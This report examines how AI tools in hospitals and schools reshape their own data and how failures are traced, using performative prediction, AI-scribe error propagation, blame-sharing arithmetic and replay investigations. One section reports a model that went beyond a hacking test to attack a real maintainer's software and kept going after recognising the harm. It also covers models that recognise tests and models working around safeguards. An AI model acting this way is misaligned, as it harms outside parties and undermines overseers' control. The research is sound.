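Retraining can still help when something other than the model changes the data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data to emergency patients from the following six years. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. This was a simulation, so the model's predictions presumably had not affected who was admitted. A real hospital will often have both kinds of change at once, and Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case.

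This problem already affects systems in use. General practitioners in Scotland can see SPARRA scores, which estimate a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that these doctors may have acted on the old version's scores, which makes it harder to develop and introduce a new one.

#### Can a developer correct for the effect?

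Vaid recommends that health systems track patients whose care a prediction has influenced. A developer could then give those patients' outcomes less weight in training, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests for models that judge whether treatment is worthwhile. But these are mostly the patients the model considered high-risk, so discounting their outcomes would leave the least data about the people who matter most.

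Another option is to train a model to predict what would happen with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, it would predict 60% either way for slow-growing tumours, but 40% with treatment and 20% without for fast-growing ones. The centre could then use these predictions to decide whom to treat. However, it had always treated everyone, so its records could not supply the figures for untreated patients. It would need data from a trial, or from hospitals that had left similar patients untreated.

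Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour randomly choosing which clinicians can use a model, then comparing the outcomes of the two groups' patients. This measures the model's benefit directly, regardless of how the AUC changes. It also produces records from clinicians who did not see the predictions, which would be useful for retraining.

### A school where the effects cancel out

A prediction that a pupil will fail can make failure more or less likely. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that Wisconsin schools received a list of pupils twice a year with a green, yellow or red label beside each name. A teacher might respond to a red label by arranging tutoring, or by moving the pupil to an easier maths group, where the pupil never learns the algebra needed for later courses. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) warns that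 "at-risk" labels can become self-fulfilling when teachers begin to see pupils as at risk.

These responses could even leave the model looking perfect. Suppose it gives each of 100 pupils a 40% chance of dropping out, and would be right if nobody acted. Half attend schools that offer tutoring, which cuts the rate to 20%. The other half attend schools that lower their expectations, which raises it to 60%. The number who drop out is

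50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6 = 40,

exactly as predicted. The model seems accurate and harmless, although its use kept ten pupils in school and caused ten others to leave. The proof about calibration does not cover this case, because it assumes that everyone responds to a given score in the same way.

Retraining would not reveal the problem either, because the new model would learn the same 40%. Finding it would require knowing what each school did, and Wisconsin had no systematic record of that. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2025) also question how much individual predictions add where inequality largely determines who drops out. If they are right, offering support to every pupil in a struggling school might achieve much of the benefit without labelling anyone.

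### When AI writes the record

Prediction tools affect records indirectly, by changing what people do, while AI scribes and drafting tools write the records themselves. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (Togunwa and Platt, 2026) cites one large US medical group where AI scribes generated more than 2.5 million notes within a year. Clinicians miss some errors when they review such notes, and *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that other staff and software may then copy, summarise or code those errors. Epic's original sepsis model learned from billing codes, so a language model's mistake that reaches those codes could become a wrong label in a prediction tool's training data.

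#### How often does a second model repeat the error?

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, planted errors in the records of 300 hospital admissions that predate AI-written notes. One language model rewrote a passage in each record, then produced a second version of the passage that mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. Another model summarised the hospital stay from each version of the full record.

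The main model tested repeated the planted diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always still described the diagnosis as a possibility, and standard quality scores did not detectably change.

A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be real errors, so some of the repetition was harmless. But the model had repeated seven of those 14, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

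The study measured one round of copying, while a real error can stay in the record for years. If four later summaries each had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating it, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − (1 − 0.246)⁴ = 68%.

The true figure would probably be lower, because a model that ignores an error once is likely to ignore it again.

Liu and colleagues also found that filling a record with accumulated AI summaries made later summaries slightly worse than adding the same amount of copied human text did. Having AI reword the copied text caused no such drop, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

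AI can also pass on people's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two AI scribes wrote notes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One repeated 11 of the errors and the other repeated 12. They repeated most errors in the interpretation of the patient's words but few in the interpretation of the clinician's, probably because they could use the clinician's original words.

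#### Training on AI-written records

All these errors arise when a model is given a faulty record as input. Training on such records could do more lasting damage, because the faults would enter the model's weights. Researchers have found that models trained repeatedly on their own output produce less varied output, an effect called model collapse.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested what happens when a model that writes chest X-ray reports is trained on AI-generated reports. The first generation learned from real reports. Each later generation started again from the original pre-trained model and saw the same real X-rays, but learned only from the previous generation's reports. After four generations, the share of reports that wrongly said there were no acute findings when the X-ray showed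 a serious problem had risen from 13.3% to 40.3%. Fewer than 1% of the reports were unique.

Rare findings are especially easy to lose. If a model mentions a condition in one report per thousand, and its successor is trained only on 1,000 of those reports, the chance that none of them mentions the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the successor cannot learn the condition from its training data.

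Hospitals are unlikely to see a collapse this severe. They have years of human-written records, clinicians correct many AI drafts, and an AI scribe works from a new conversation each time. In experiments by He and colleagues, mixing real data into each round slowed the decline, while generating more synthetic text did not prevent it. Their models were also weak to begin with. In a separate test on discharge summaries, physicians rewrote about 57% of the text even when the model had trained only on real summaries. Some of the X-ray results are also hard to reconcile. In one analysis, detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, while in another the final model reported the condition in 95% of images.

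A milder version of the problem is more plausible. Clinicians often miss omissions when they check a draft, so a symptom that AI scribes tend to leave out could gradually become rarer in the records, and then in the output of models trained on them. Togunwa and Platt found few studies of how AI-written notes affect later models. They also list the lack of labels on these notes as a gap in current practice. Without labels, a developer can't tell how much of its training data AI wrote.

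## Why is it hard to say where a risk came from?

If AI-written notes were labelled, a developer would know more about its training data. But even a hospital with perfect records could struggle to say where an injury came from, because most injuries have several causes and removing any one of them might have prevented the harm. The people who know about each cause also tend to work for different organisations.

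### Harm usually needs several conditions at once

Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have the same difficulty. Many use the sufficient-cause model. *Sufficient component cause simulations* explains that in this model, no single cause produces a disease alone, and the disease occurs when a complete set of causes comes together.

The hypothetical overdose from an outdated web page had such a set of causes. The model had stored the old dose, a clinician asked about that drug, nothing compared the answer with the hospital's own list, and the clinician accepted the answer. If any one of these had been missing, the overdose would not have happened in that way.

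*Unraveling Causality* distinguishes between the questions "why does it happen?" and "what if?" A hospital asks the first when it investigates an overdose and the second when it decides what to fix. The answers can conflict. Suppose an AI assistant gives an outdated dose in the morning and a nurse administers it. If the assistant had given the right dose, a doctor would have copied the same outdated one from a printed chart an hour later. The assistant caused this overdose, but correcting it would not have prevented the patient from being overdosed.

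Epidemiologists call a case "etiologic" if a factor played a part in it, and "excess" if it would not have occurred without that factor. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* traces these terms to work by Greenland and Robins. Comparing failure rates can reveal the excess, but it can't identify every case in which a fault played a part.

### Two faults on one ward

Even the excess is hard to divide, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hospital uses a model to flag patients who need an urgent review. The model may have learned from flawed data, and the ward staff may be too rushed to check its output. The table gives failures per 1,000 cases, where a failure is a patient who needed an urgent review and did not get one.

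| | Ward has time to check | Ward is rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound data | 1 | 4 |
| Flawed data | 3 | 16 |

With both faults there are 16 failures, 15 more than with neither. Correcting the data alone would prevent 12 failures, leaving 4, and ending the rush alone would prevent 13, leaving 3. Together that makes 25, although the two faults add only 15 failures.

The sum is too large because it counts some failures twice. If neither fault ever prevents a failure, at least 10 of the 16 occur only when both faults are present, so fixing either fault would prevent them. The hospital could therefore truthfully report both that correcting the data would prevent 75% of its failures and that ending the rush would prevent 81%. The same thing happens in real health statistics. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease attributed to several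 exposures can total more than 100%.

Each remedy also prevents fewer failures if the hospital has already applied the other. Giving staff time to check prevents only 3 failures once the data are sound, and correcting the data prevents only 2 once staff have that time.

As a result, the developer and the hospital can each attribute most of the failures to the other. The developer tests its model with unhurried clinicians, finds that the flaw adds 2 failures, and concludes that the rushed ward is responsible for the other 13. The hospital had 4 failures with an earlier version of the model that lacked the flaw, when the ward was just as rushed. It concludes that rushing adds 3 failures and that the flaw is responsible for the other 12. Both accounts add up to 15, and neither contains a mistake. They differ because each organisation measured its own fault in the absence of the other's, which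 is when it does the least damage.

### Splitting the difference

The Shapley value, a method from economics, settles such arguments by averaging. It adds the faults in every possible order, records how many failures each one adds when its turn comes, and takes the mean:

Flawed data: (2 + 12) ÷ 2 = 7

Rushed ward: (13 + 3) ÷ 2 = 8

The shares now add up to 15. We can also calculate them by giving each fault the failures it causes alone, 2 and 3, and splitting the remaining 10, which come from the interaction, equally between the two faults.

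*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the method was originally a way to divide money that several producers had earned together. Epidemiologists also use it for disease. In *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys* (2009), Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke applied it to risk factors for heart and circulatory disease, removing the factors in every possible order and averaging the results.

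The figures of 7 for the data and 8 for the ward depend on the even split, which is a convention. Other rules fit the same four failure rates equally well, so these figures can't be taken as the true contributions.

| Rule for the 10 failures from the interaction | Flawed data | Rushed ward |
|---|---|---|
| Split them equally (Shapley value) | 7 | 8 |
| Split them in proportion to each fault's effect alone | 6 | 9 |
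| Assign them all to the ward | 2 | 13 |
| Assign them all to the data | 12 | 3 |

The case for the Shapley value rests on principles of fairness, so more data on failures would not show which rule is right. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes three principles for dividing a group's blame: the shares must add up to the total, swapping the parties' roles must swap their shares, and a party whose contributions grow must never receive a smaller share. A proof from 1985 shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. But people can reasonably reject one of them. For example, if the developer knew about the flaw and kept quiet, a court might not want a rule that treats the two parties alike.

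The answer also depends on how someone counts the causes. Suppose the ward is rushed only when it is both short of nurses and unusually full. If an analyst lists these as separate causes, flawed data comes last, when it adds 12 failures, in only a third of the possible orders. In the rest it adds 2. Its share becomes

(2 + 2 + 12) ÷ 3 = 5.3,

down from 7, although nothing about the data or the ward has changed.

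A hospital choosing what to fix needs the savings, 12 and 13, and the cost of each remedy, but not these shares. Shares matter when several organisations have to divide a bill, such as compensation for injured patients. Those organisations should agree on the rule for dividing it before they calculate the shares.

### Every part can work as specified

In the ward example, someone could point to a flaw. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into industrial disasters to stress that accidents can also happen when no component has failed. Engineers check each part against its specification, but a specification covers only the conditions its writers thought of, and rarely what the other parts will do.

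In an invented example, a hospital's records system marks any entry more than five years old as "historical", as its specification requires. A summarising tool leaves out historical entries, as its own specification requires, so that doctors can read its summaries quickly. A patient's penicillin allergy was recorded in childhood, so the summary omits it. Both products would pass their tests, and each supplier could show that its software had done what the hospital ordered. The hazard comes from using the two products together, which nobody was responsible for testing.

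A fatal car crash in Florida in 2016 shows why the source of a risk can be hard to identify. A Tesla on its "Autopilot" setting drove into a lorry that was crossing the road. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts that Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers need to stay engaged. US investigators accepted that both drivers had made errors. But they also found that Tesla's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods, and that its automated control system "was not designed to, and could not" identify the crossing lorry. The failure to brake was therefore not a malfunction, and an investigator who looked only for a broken part would probably have blamed the driver.

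Kroll and colleagues expect the same to happen in hospitals. They argue that if a chatbot recommends a medicine that a patient should not take, people will blame the nurse whose job was to catch the error. The nurse's mistake is the easiest to see because it came last. It may also be the hardest for the hospital to prevent, if the nurse had no time to check and the tool gave no sign that its recommendation might be wrong.

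### The same flaw can be harmless or dangerous

The source of a risk is even harder to find when the same flaw causes harm in one setting but not in another. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to be able to disable it before they start work. An inspector would need to know where the robot was used to tell which protection was missing.

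Good results in one setting can be misleading in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. A supplier that offers a hospital evidence from another hospital is making a similar argument, and the hospital would need to ask what differs between the two cases.

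Even the safety of a chatbot's answer can depend on who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers to common health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, both with and without a profile of the person who would receive it. Health and finance professionals wrote the profiles.

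Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe", and for people with few difficulties they scored 5 to 6. The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable people, who might be chronically ill, in debt and isolated. Adding up to five personal facts to the question, so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, did not fully close the gap, even with the facts that professionals considered most relevant.

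The size of the drop is uncertain because the team did not formally check the scores against those of human experts, and a model may become more cautious whenever it reads about illness or debt. The team also did not measure actual harm. But a drop is plausible, because advice to take up vigorous exercise suits many people and could kill someone with an undiagnosed heart condition. A developer who tests that advice on an average user would find nothing wrong.

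### Nobody sees the whole chain

To fill in the table of ward failures, someone would need to compare sound and flawed data under both calm and rushed conditions, but the knowledge needed to do this is spread across at least three organisations.

| Organisation | What it usually knows | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, earlier versions of the model, its own test results | Local records and routines, and what happened after an answer |
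| Supplier | Its instructions to the model, its templates, the links to local records | The developer's training data, and how hurried staff use the product |
| Hospital or school | Its staffing, its routines and many of the outcomes | Training data, other customers' failures and sometimes the model's version |

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that building products on another company's model makes this worse by putting more distance between the programmers and the people who understand the setting. A developer may not know that a hospital uses "historical" to mean old instead of resolved, and the hospital may not know that the distinction affects the software.

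Outsiders can sometimes gather the missing information. Researchers exposed the racial bias in the US care-management tool by comparing its scores with patients' costs and health records. Without the health records, they would have found only that the model predicted costs accurately. Health records alone would have shown them unequal illness but not the tool's part in it.

Knowledge can also get lost inside one organisation. Kroll and colleagues describe how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, interest rates rose and the bank collapsed. Similarly, a supplier's engineers might know of a weakness that the staff who write the user guide never hear about.

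Records help if they include the reasons for decisions. Software tools automatically keep old versions of code, but Kroll and colleagues point out that teams usually record changes in a product's goals only in scattered notes, if at all. A hospital might be able to prove that someone lowered an alert threshold in March but not find out why. However, Kroll and colleagues also warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, and that few studies have examined whether documenting AI models makes anyone safer.

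### Does safety belong to the model or to the whole system?

These difficulties have led some researchers to argue that safety belongs to the whole sociotechnical system, meaning the technology and the people, rules and organisation around it. In their view, a model cannot be safe or unsafe by itself. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering whose best-known figure is Nancy Leveson.

Leveson's central claim is that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Dobbe gives the example of facial recognition, which can work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. Dobbe also points out that weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. The dose limits in the earlier example would likewise let a hospital tolerate an unreliable model.

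Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. If he only means that safety depends on the setting, the same is true of a scalpel, and the claim gives a hospital no reason to prefer a simpler tool. His better argument is that large models are too complex for anyone to fully understand what they do inside, and engineers find it easier to build safeguards around a product whose behaviour they can predict. That is a reason to use a simpler tool where one will do the job, but it doesn't show that hospitals can't use general models safely.

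#### What a model can't know

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more specific argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Suppose someone asks a model for an email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and includes a link. The email could be ordinary office work or phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening a harmful page. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse to write ordinary emails. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about homework, since a model lacks the information to determine whether a question comes from a pupil's assignment.

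They limit the claim mainly to misuse. They accept that some content is harmful however it is used, and that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. They are therefore closer to their critics on wrong drug doses than their title suggests.

#### What travels with a model

Cullen O'Keefe replied to them in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024). He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

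The best reason to work on the model is that every hospital and school that uses it gets the dangerous knowledge, false facts and bad tendencies in its weights. Researchers can also study and reduce these before anyone installs the model, as *Deep Ignorance* did for dangerous knowledge and *Alignment Pretraining* did for harmful tendencies.

Such work can be worthwhile even if the harm depends heavily on the setting. Suppose 100 rushed wards and 400 calm ones use the flawed model from the earlier example, each for 1,000 cases. If the developer corrects the data, the number of failures prevented is

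100 × 12 + 400 × 2 = 2,000.

Ending the rush on one ward prevents 13. The flaw does six times as much damage on a rushed ward as on a calm one, but correcting it once helps all 500.

#### Testing the case for the model

In the Turkish maths experiment, the chatbot that readily gave full answers lowered exam scores, while the one that gave hints did not, even though both ran on the same model. This makes it hard to argue that such problems should be fixed in the model.

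The system view is clearly right in this case. The habit of giving full answers was already in the model, but it isn't a flaw in other uses. A teacher preparing an answer sheet wants the full solution, and so does an accountant checking a sum. Training the habit out would make the model worse for them. The developer could offer a separate mode for pupils, but someone would still have to make sure that pupils used it.

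The fault in the care-management tool is harder to assign to a single source. Kroll and colleagues present it as an organisational failure, because the tool's makers worried about bias and still overlooked the problem with predicting cost. That fairly describes how the fault arose, but the remedy was to change what the model predicted, and the manufacturer could make that change for all its customers.

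#### Testing the case for the system

Dangerous biological knowledge tests Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks the context to judge a user's intentions. The argument is strong against refusals, because most questions a would-be attacker asks are ordinary biology. It is weaker against filtering training data, which doesn't require the model to judge intentions because it removes the knowledge for everyone, including legitimate users.

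The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also objects that knowledge is only one step in a biological attack, which requires materials, equipment and practical skill too. It proposes screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. It also argues that depending on model restrictions is fragile, because one technical breakthrough could make capable models cheap to train.

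This is a good case for adding outside defences, and it is supported by the finding that filtered models can use facts from supplied text. It is a weaker case against filtering, since having to find the missing knowledge elsewhere still makes an attack harder. Institutions that use a model can't do much about this risk either. An attacker would have little need for a hospital's copy, so the useful safeguards are with the developer and the companies that sell the materials.

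#### When the model works against its safeguards

Harmful tendencies are the hardest case for the system view. A flight crew can plan around a bad weather forecast because the forecast does not respond to their precautions. A model that can send messages and change records might get around a precaution if it had a tendency to do so. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside controls would be enough even if the model were not aligned.

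For a hospital assistant that only drafts letters, outside controls are probably enough if someone has time to read the letters. The objection becomes stronger as hospitals let models act without anyone checking first. Even then, testing the model alone may not reveal the tendency. The models that misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training examples had passed the usual tests, so a developer would need to know something about the hospital's real prompts to find it.

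Using one model to watch another is an obvious safeguard, but the knowledge needed to judge whether it works is again split between developers. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If both learned an outdated dose from the same web pages, the second could approve the first one's mistake. Safety engineers call it a common mode failure when two parts fail in the same way at the same time. A hospital that bought the models from separate suppliers might reasonably think it had an independent check, but it would need information from both developers to find out.

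## How can a particular failure be traced to its source?

Even if no organisation sees the whole chain behind a failure, investigators can learn a lot by changing one part of the chain at a time and checking whether the failure goes away. In an invented case, a 74-year-old woman takes apixaban, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. A hospital admits her, pauses the apixaban before a procedure and restarts it two days later. A language model drafts her discharge summary, which lists her six other medicines but not the apixaban, and a doctor signs it. Her family doctor's practice updates her prescriptions from the summary, so she stops taking the drug. Three weeks later she has a stroke.

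If apixaban is missing from a signed summary, the model may have left it out even though it was in the input, the connection to the hospital's records may never have supplied it, or the doctor may have deleted it by mistake. To find out which, investigators need the exact text the model received, the supplier's instructions, the model's version, the draft, and the signed summary. If the hospital kept only the signed summary, they can't tell whether the draft included apixaban.

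### Replaying a case with one fact changed

In a replay, investigators rerun the same version of the model on the same input, then change one element and compare the results. They have to repeat each test because a language model's output usually varies from run to run. If a model omits a drug in 5% of drafts, the chance that 20 replays all include it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. They would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission.

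The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used replays to investigate an incident in its own testing. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 hacking exercises on simulated networks and access to the real internet. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

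The model's written reasoning had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers made such a summary at the point just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the internet.

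Even with all 16 additions, the model continued the attack in every replay. But when the team asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Lack of information therefore doesn't explain why it continued. An explicit instruction not to attack had a much larger effect, although the model still attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

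#### What the replays could not settle

Investigators can also replace the model. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. This comparison doesn't show why the behaviour changed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed to the improvement in newer models, while AISI can't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that its alignment might be being tested, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

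The replays also could not show which part of the training was responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured completing tasks too strongly, but say they don't know enough about the training to be confident. They had unusually good access, including the model's full written reasoning and Anthropic's cooperation, and few hospitals could expect as much.

The incident had other sources besides the model. XenoSpectrum reports that faulty instructions in some exercises put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, without which the model could not have reached the maintainer.

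### Tracing the missing blood thinner

A discharge summary is much easier to replay than a long hacking exercise. The investigators begin by reading the model's input, which takes a few minutes. It includes a note that staff had paused the apixaban, but not the later order to restart it. They then generate 50 drafts under each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Change | Drafts that neither list apixaban nor ask about it |
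|---|---|
| None | 46 of 50 |
| Add the missing restart order | 3 of 50 |
| Use a different model | 44 of 50 |
| Instruct the model to query every paused medicine | 5 of 50 |

The main fault is in the record connection, because supplying the missing order nearly always corrects the draft. Another model would have done little better with the same input, though the supplier could have compensated with a better instruction. Three omissions remain even with a complete record, so the model also has a smaller fault that repairing the connection would not remove.

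Other findings would have pointed elsewhere:

| Finding | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The input included the restart order, but this model usually omits the drug and others do not | Model |
| The input included the order, but several models omit the drug until someone changes the instructions | Supplier's instructions |
| The draft listed the drug, but the signed summary does not | Review, because someone deleted it |
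| The draft omitted the drug, and doctors notice this much more often with more time or a better display | Review, in addition to whatever caused the omission |

#### Testing the review step

The doctor missed the omission, but reviewers often miss what a draft leaves out, so the investigators can't learn much about the review process from one miss. They therefore give the faulty draft, mixed with sound drafts from old cases, to 60 other doctors randomly assigned to three groups of 20. Four doctors in the first group, working under normal conditions, notice the omission. Six notice it in the second group, which has twice as much time, and 16 in the third, whose screens also show the medicines the patient was taking on admission. The display seems to matter more than the time pressure.

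Doctors who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than usual, just as a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The differences between the groups are therefore more informative than the number of doctors in each group who notice the omission.

The investigators can now report that supplying the restart order would probably have prevented the omission, and that showing doctors the admission list would probably have led one of them to correct it. They don't need to divide the blame between the connection and the review, and any division could be arbitrary.

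#### Did the omission cause the stroke, and who else is at risk?

Pharmacy records can show whether the patient collected any apixaban after she went home. If she did not, the omission probably contributed to the stroke, but the investigators can't be certain, because some people have strokes while taking the drug.

They also need to find other patients with the same gap in their records. They should start from the hospital's medicine orders, find every patient for whom staff paused and restarted a blood thinner, and compare those orders with the signed summaries. Searching the AI drafts for "apixaban" would miss patients whose drafts omit the drug.

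Anthropic had a similar problem when it looked for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that found three incidents. The search had missed a set of records in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then used software to scan about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search missed the fourth incident partly because it covered the wrong records, so examining those records more carefully would not have found it.

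### Looking for the source in the training data

If the replays had pointed to the model, the developer could have looked for the cause in its training. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and see whether the fault disappears. Earlier experiments did this for biological knowledge and text about misbehaving AI, but only with small models. Training one model in the study of text about AI took about 20,000 hours on a specialised chip. Training three copies with the suspect data and three without, to allow for chance, would take 120,000 hours, or $240,000 if a chip cost $2 an hour. The same test on the largest commercial models would cost far more.

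Fine-tuning is much cheaper to repeat. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one fine-tuning run on a small model at about $50, so a supplier that suspects its own examples caused a failure could usually afford to test them. It should still train several copies, because models trained on identical data can behave differently.

#### Estimating the influence of each document

Training-data attribution tries to estimate what removing a document would do without retraining the model. One common approach uses influence functions. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the loss on the answer under investigation, which is a list of how much that loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Let *g*ₓ be the gradient for one training document *x*. If the model trained on *n* documents, removing *x* would change the loss on the answer by roughly

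(1/*n*) *g*ₐᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ₓ,

where *H* is a table describing how the training loss curves as the weights change together. A large positive result means that the answer would become less likely without the document. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to use rough approximations. They also need a gradient for every document they want to rank.

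Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence could be misleading when many documents contain the same error. In the earlier dosing example, ten of 100 pages gave an old dose, and the best predictor gave that dose a 10% chance. Removing one of those pages would lower the chance only to 9 in 99, or 9.1%, so each page would seem to matter little, even though removing all ten would lower it to zero. Attribution also can't identify a document that was never in the training data, which matters if the model makes a mistake because it saw too few examples.

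Attribution is best used to list possible sources of a failure, which the developer can then check by retraining. Masud and Parvez did this by repeating fine-tuning with the most influential words ignored, but their dataset of medical advice was small. Checking a ranking of pre-training documents this way would be as expensive as any other pre-training experiment.

### Examining the model's internal activity

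Researchers can also study the numbers a model calculates as it processes text. They look for features, which are patterns in these numbers that correspond to a concept or a kind of behaviour. A feature that appears whenever the fault occurs may not be its cause. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probes researchers train to detect a concept in a model find correlations, not causes. To test for a cause, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes too.

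Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small example of tracing a failure to its source. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question. They traced much of the drop to one feature related to refusal, and suppressing it raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature caused much of the drop, although the task was very simple and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

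Finding the right feature is harder when a fault is more complicated. OpenAI narrowed the search by comparing 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and selecting the 100 features whose contributions differed most. It then tested separately whether those features caused the bad behaviour. An investigator could similarly compare discharge drafts that include apixaban with drafts that omit it.

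A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe the activity and another to reconstruct it from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanations, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

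#### How much of a model can researchers explain?

Researchers still cannot fully explain how a large model produces its answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved away from seeking a full explanation, a long-standing goal that has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey considers translation into text promising, but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

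In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers a more optimistic working hypothesis that people can now understand most of the individual units, called neurons, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, understanding each neuron would not immediately explain why a model left a drug out of one summary, since many neurons contribute to every word.

These methods require specialists and access to the model's weights, so a hospital that rents a hosted model can't use them itself. In the apixaban case, it wouldn't need to, because the replays had already shown that the restart order was missing.

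### Finding unsafe interactions before an accident

The hospital might have found the gap before anyone was hurt. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted a method from system safety called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Instead of checking each component separately, analysts examine how people, software and organisations control one another and what information they receive in return. The method has four steps, shown here for the discharge summary:

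1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is injury to a patient, and the hazard is a patient going home with an incomplete medicine list. The analysts also decide which parts of the system the hospital can control, such as the record connection and the doctor's screen.
2. **Draw the control loops.** The doctor controls the summary by editing and signing it. The doctor's feedback is the draft and whatever else the screen shows.
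3. **List unsafe control actions.** These include doing something harmful, failing to do something necessary, and acting at the wrong time. One example is signing a summary that lacks a medicine the patient should still take.
4. **Work out how each unsafe action could happen.** The connection might supply the order that paused a drug but not the one that restarted it. The doctor might also assume that the software had compared the draft with the admission list.

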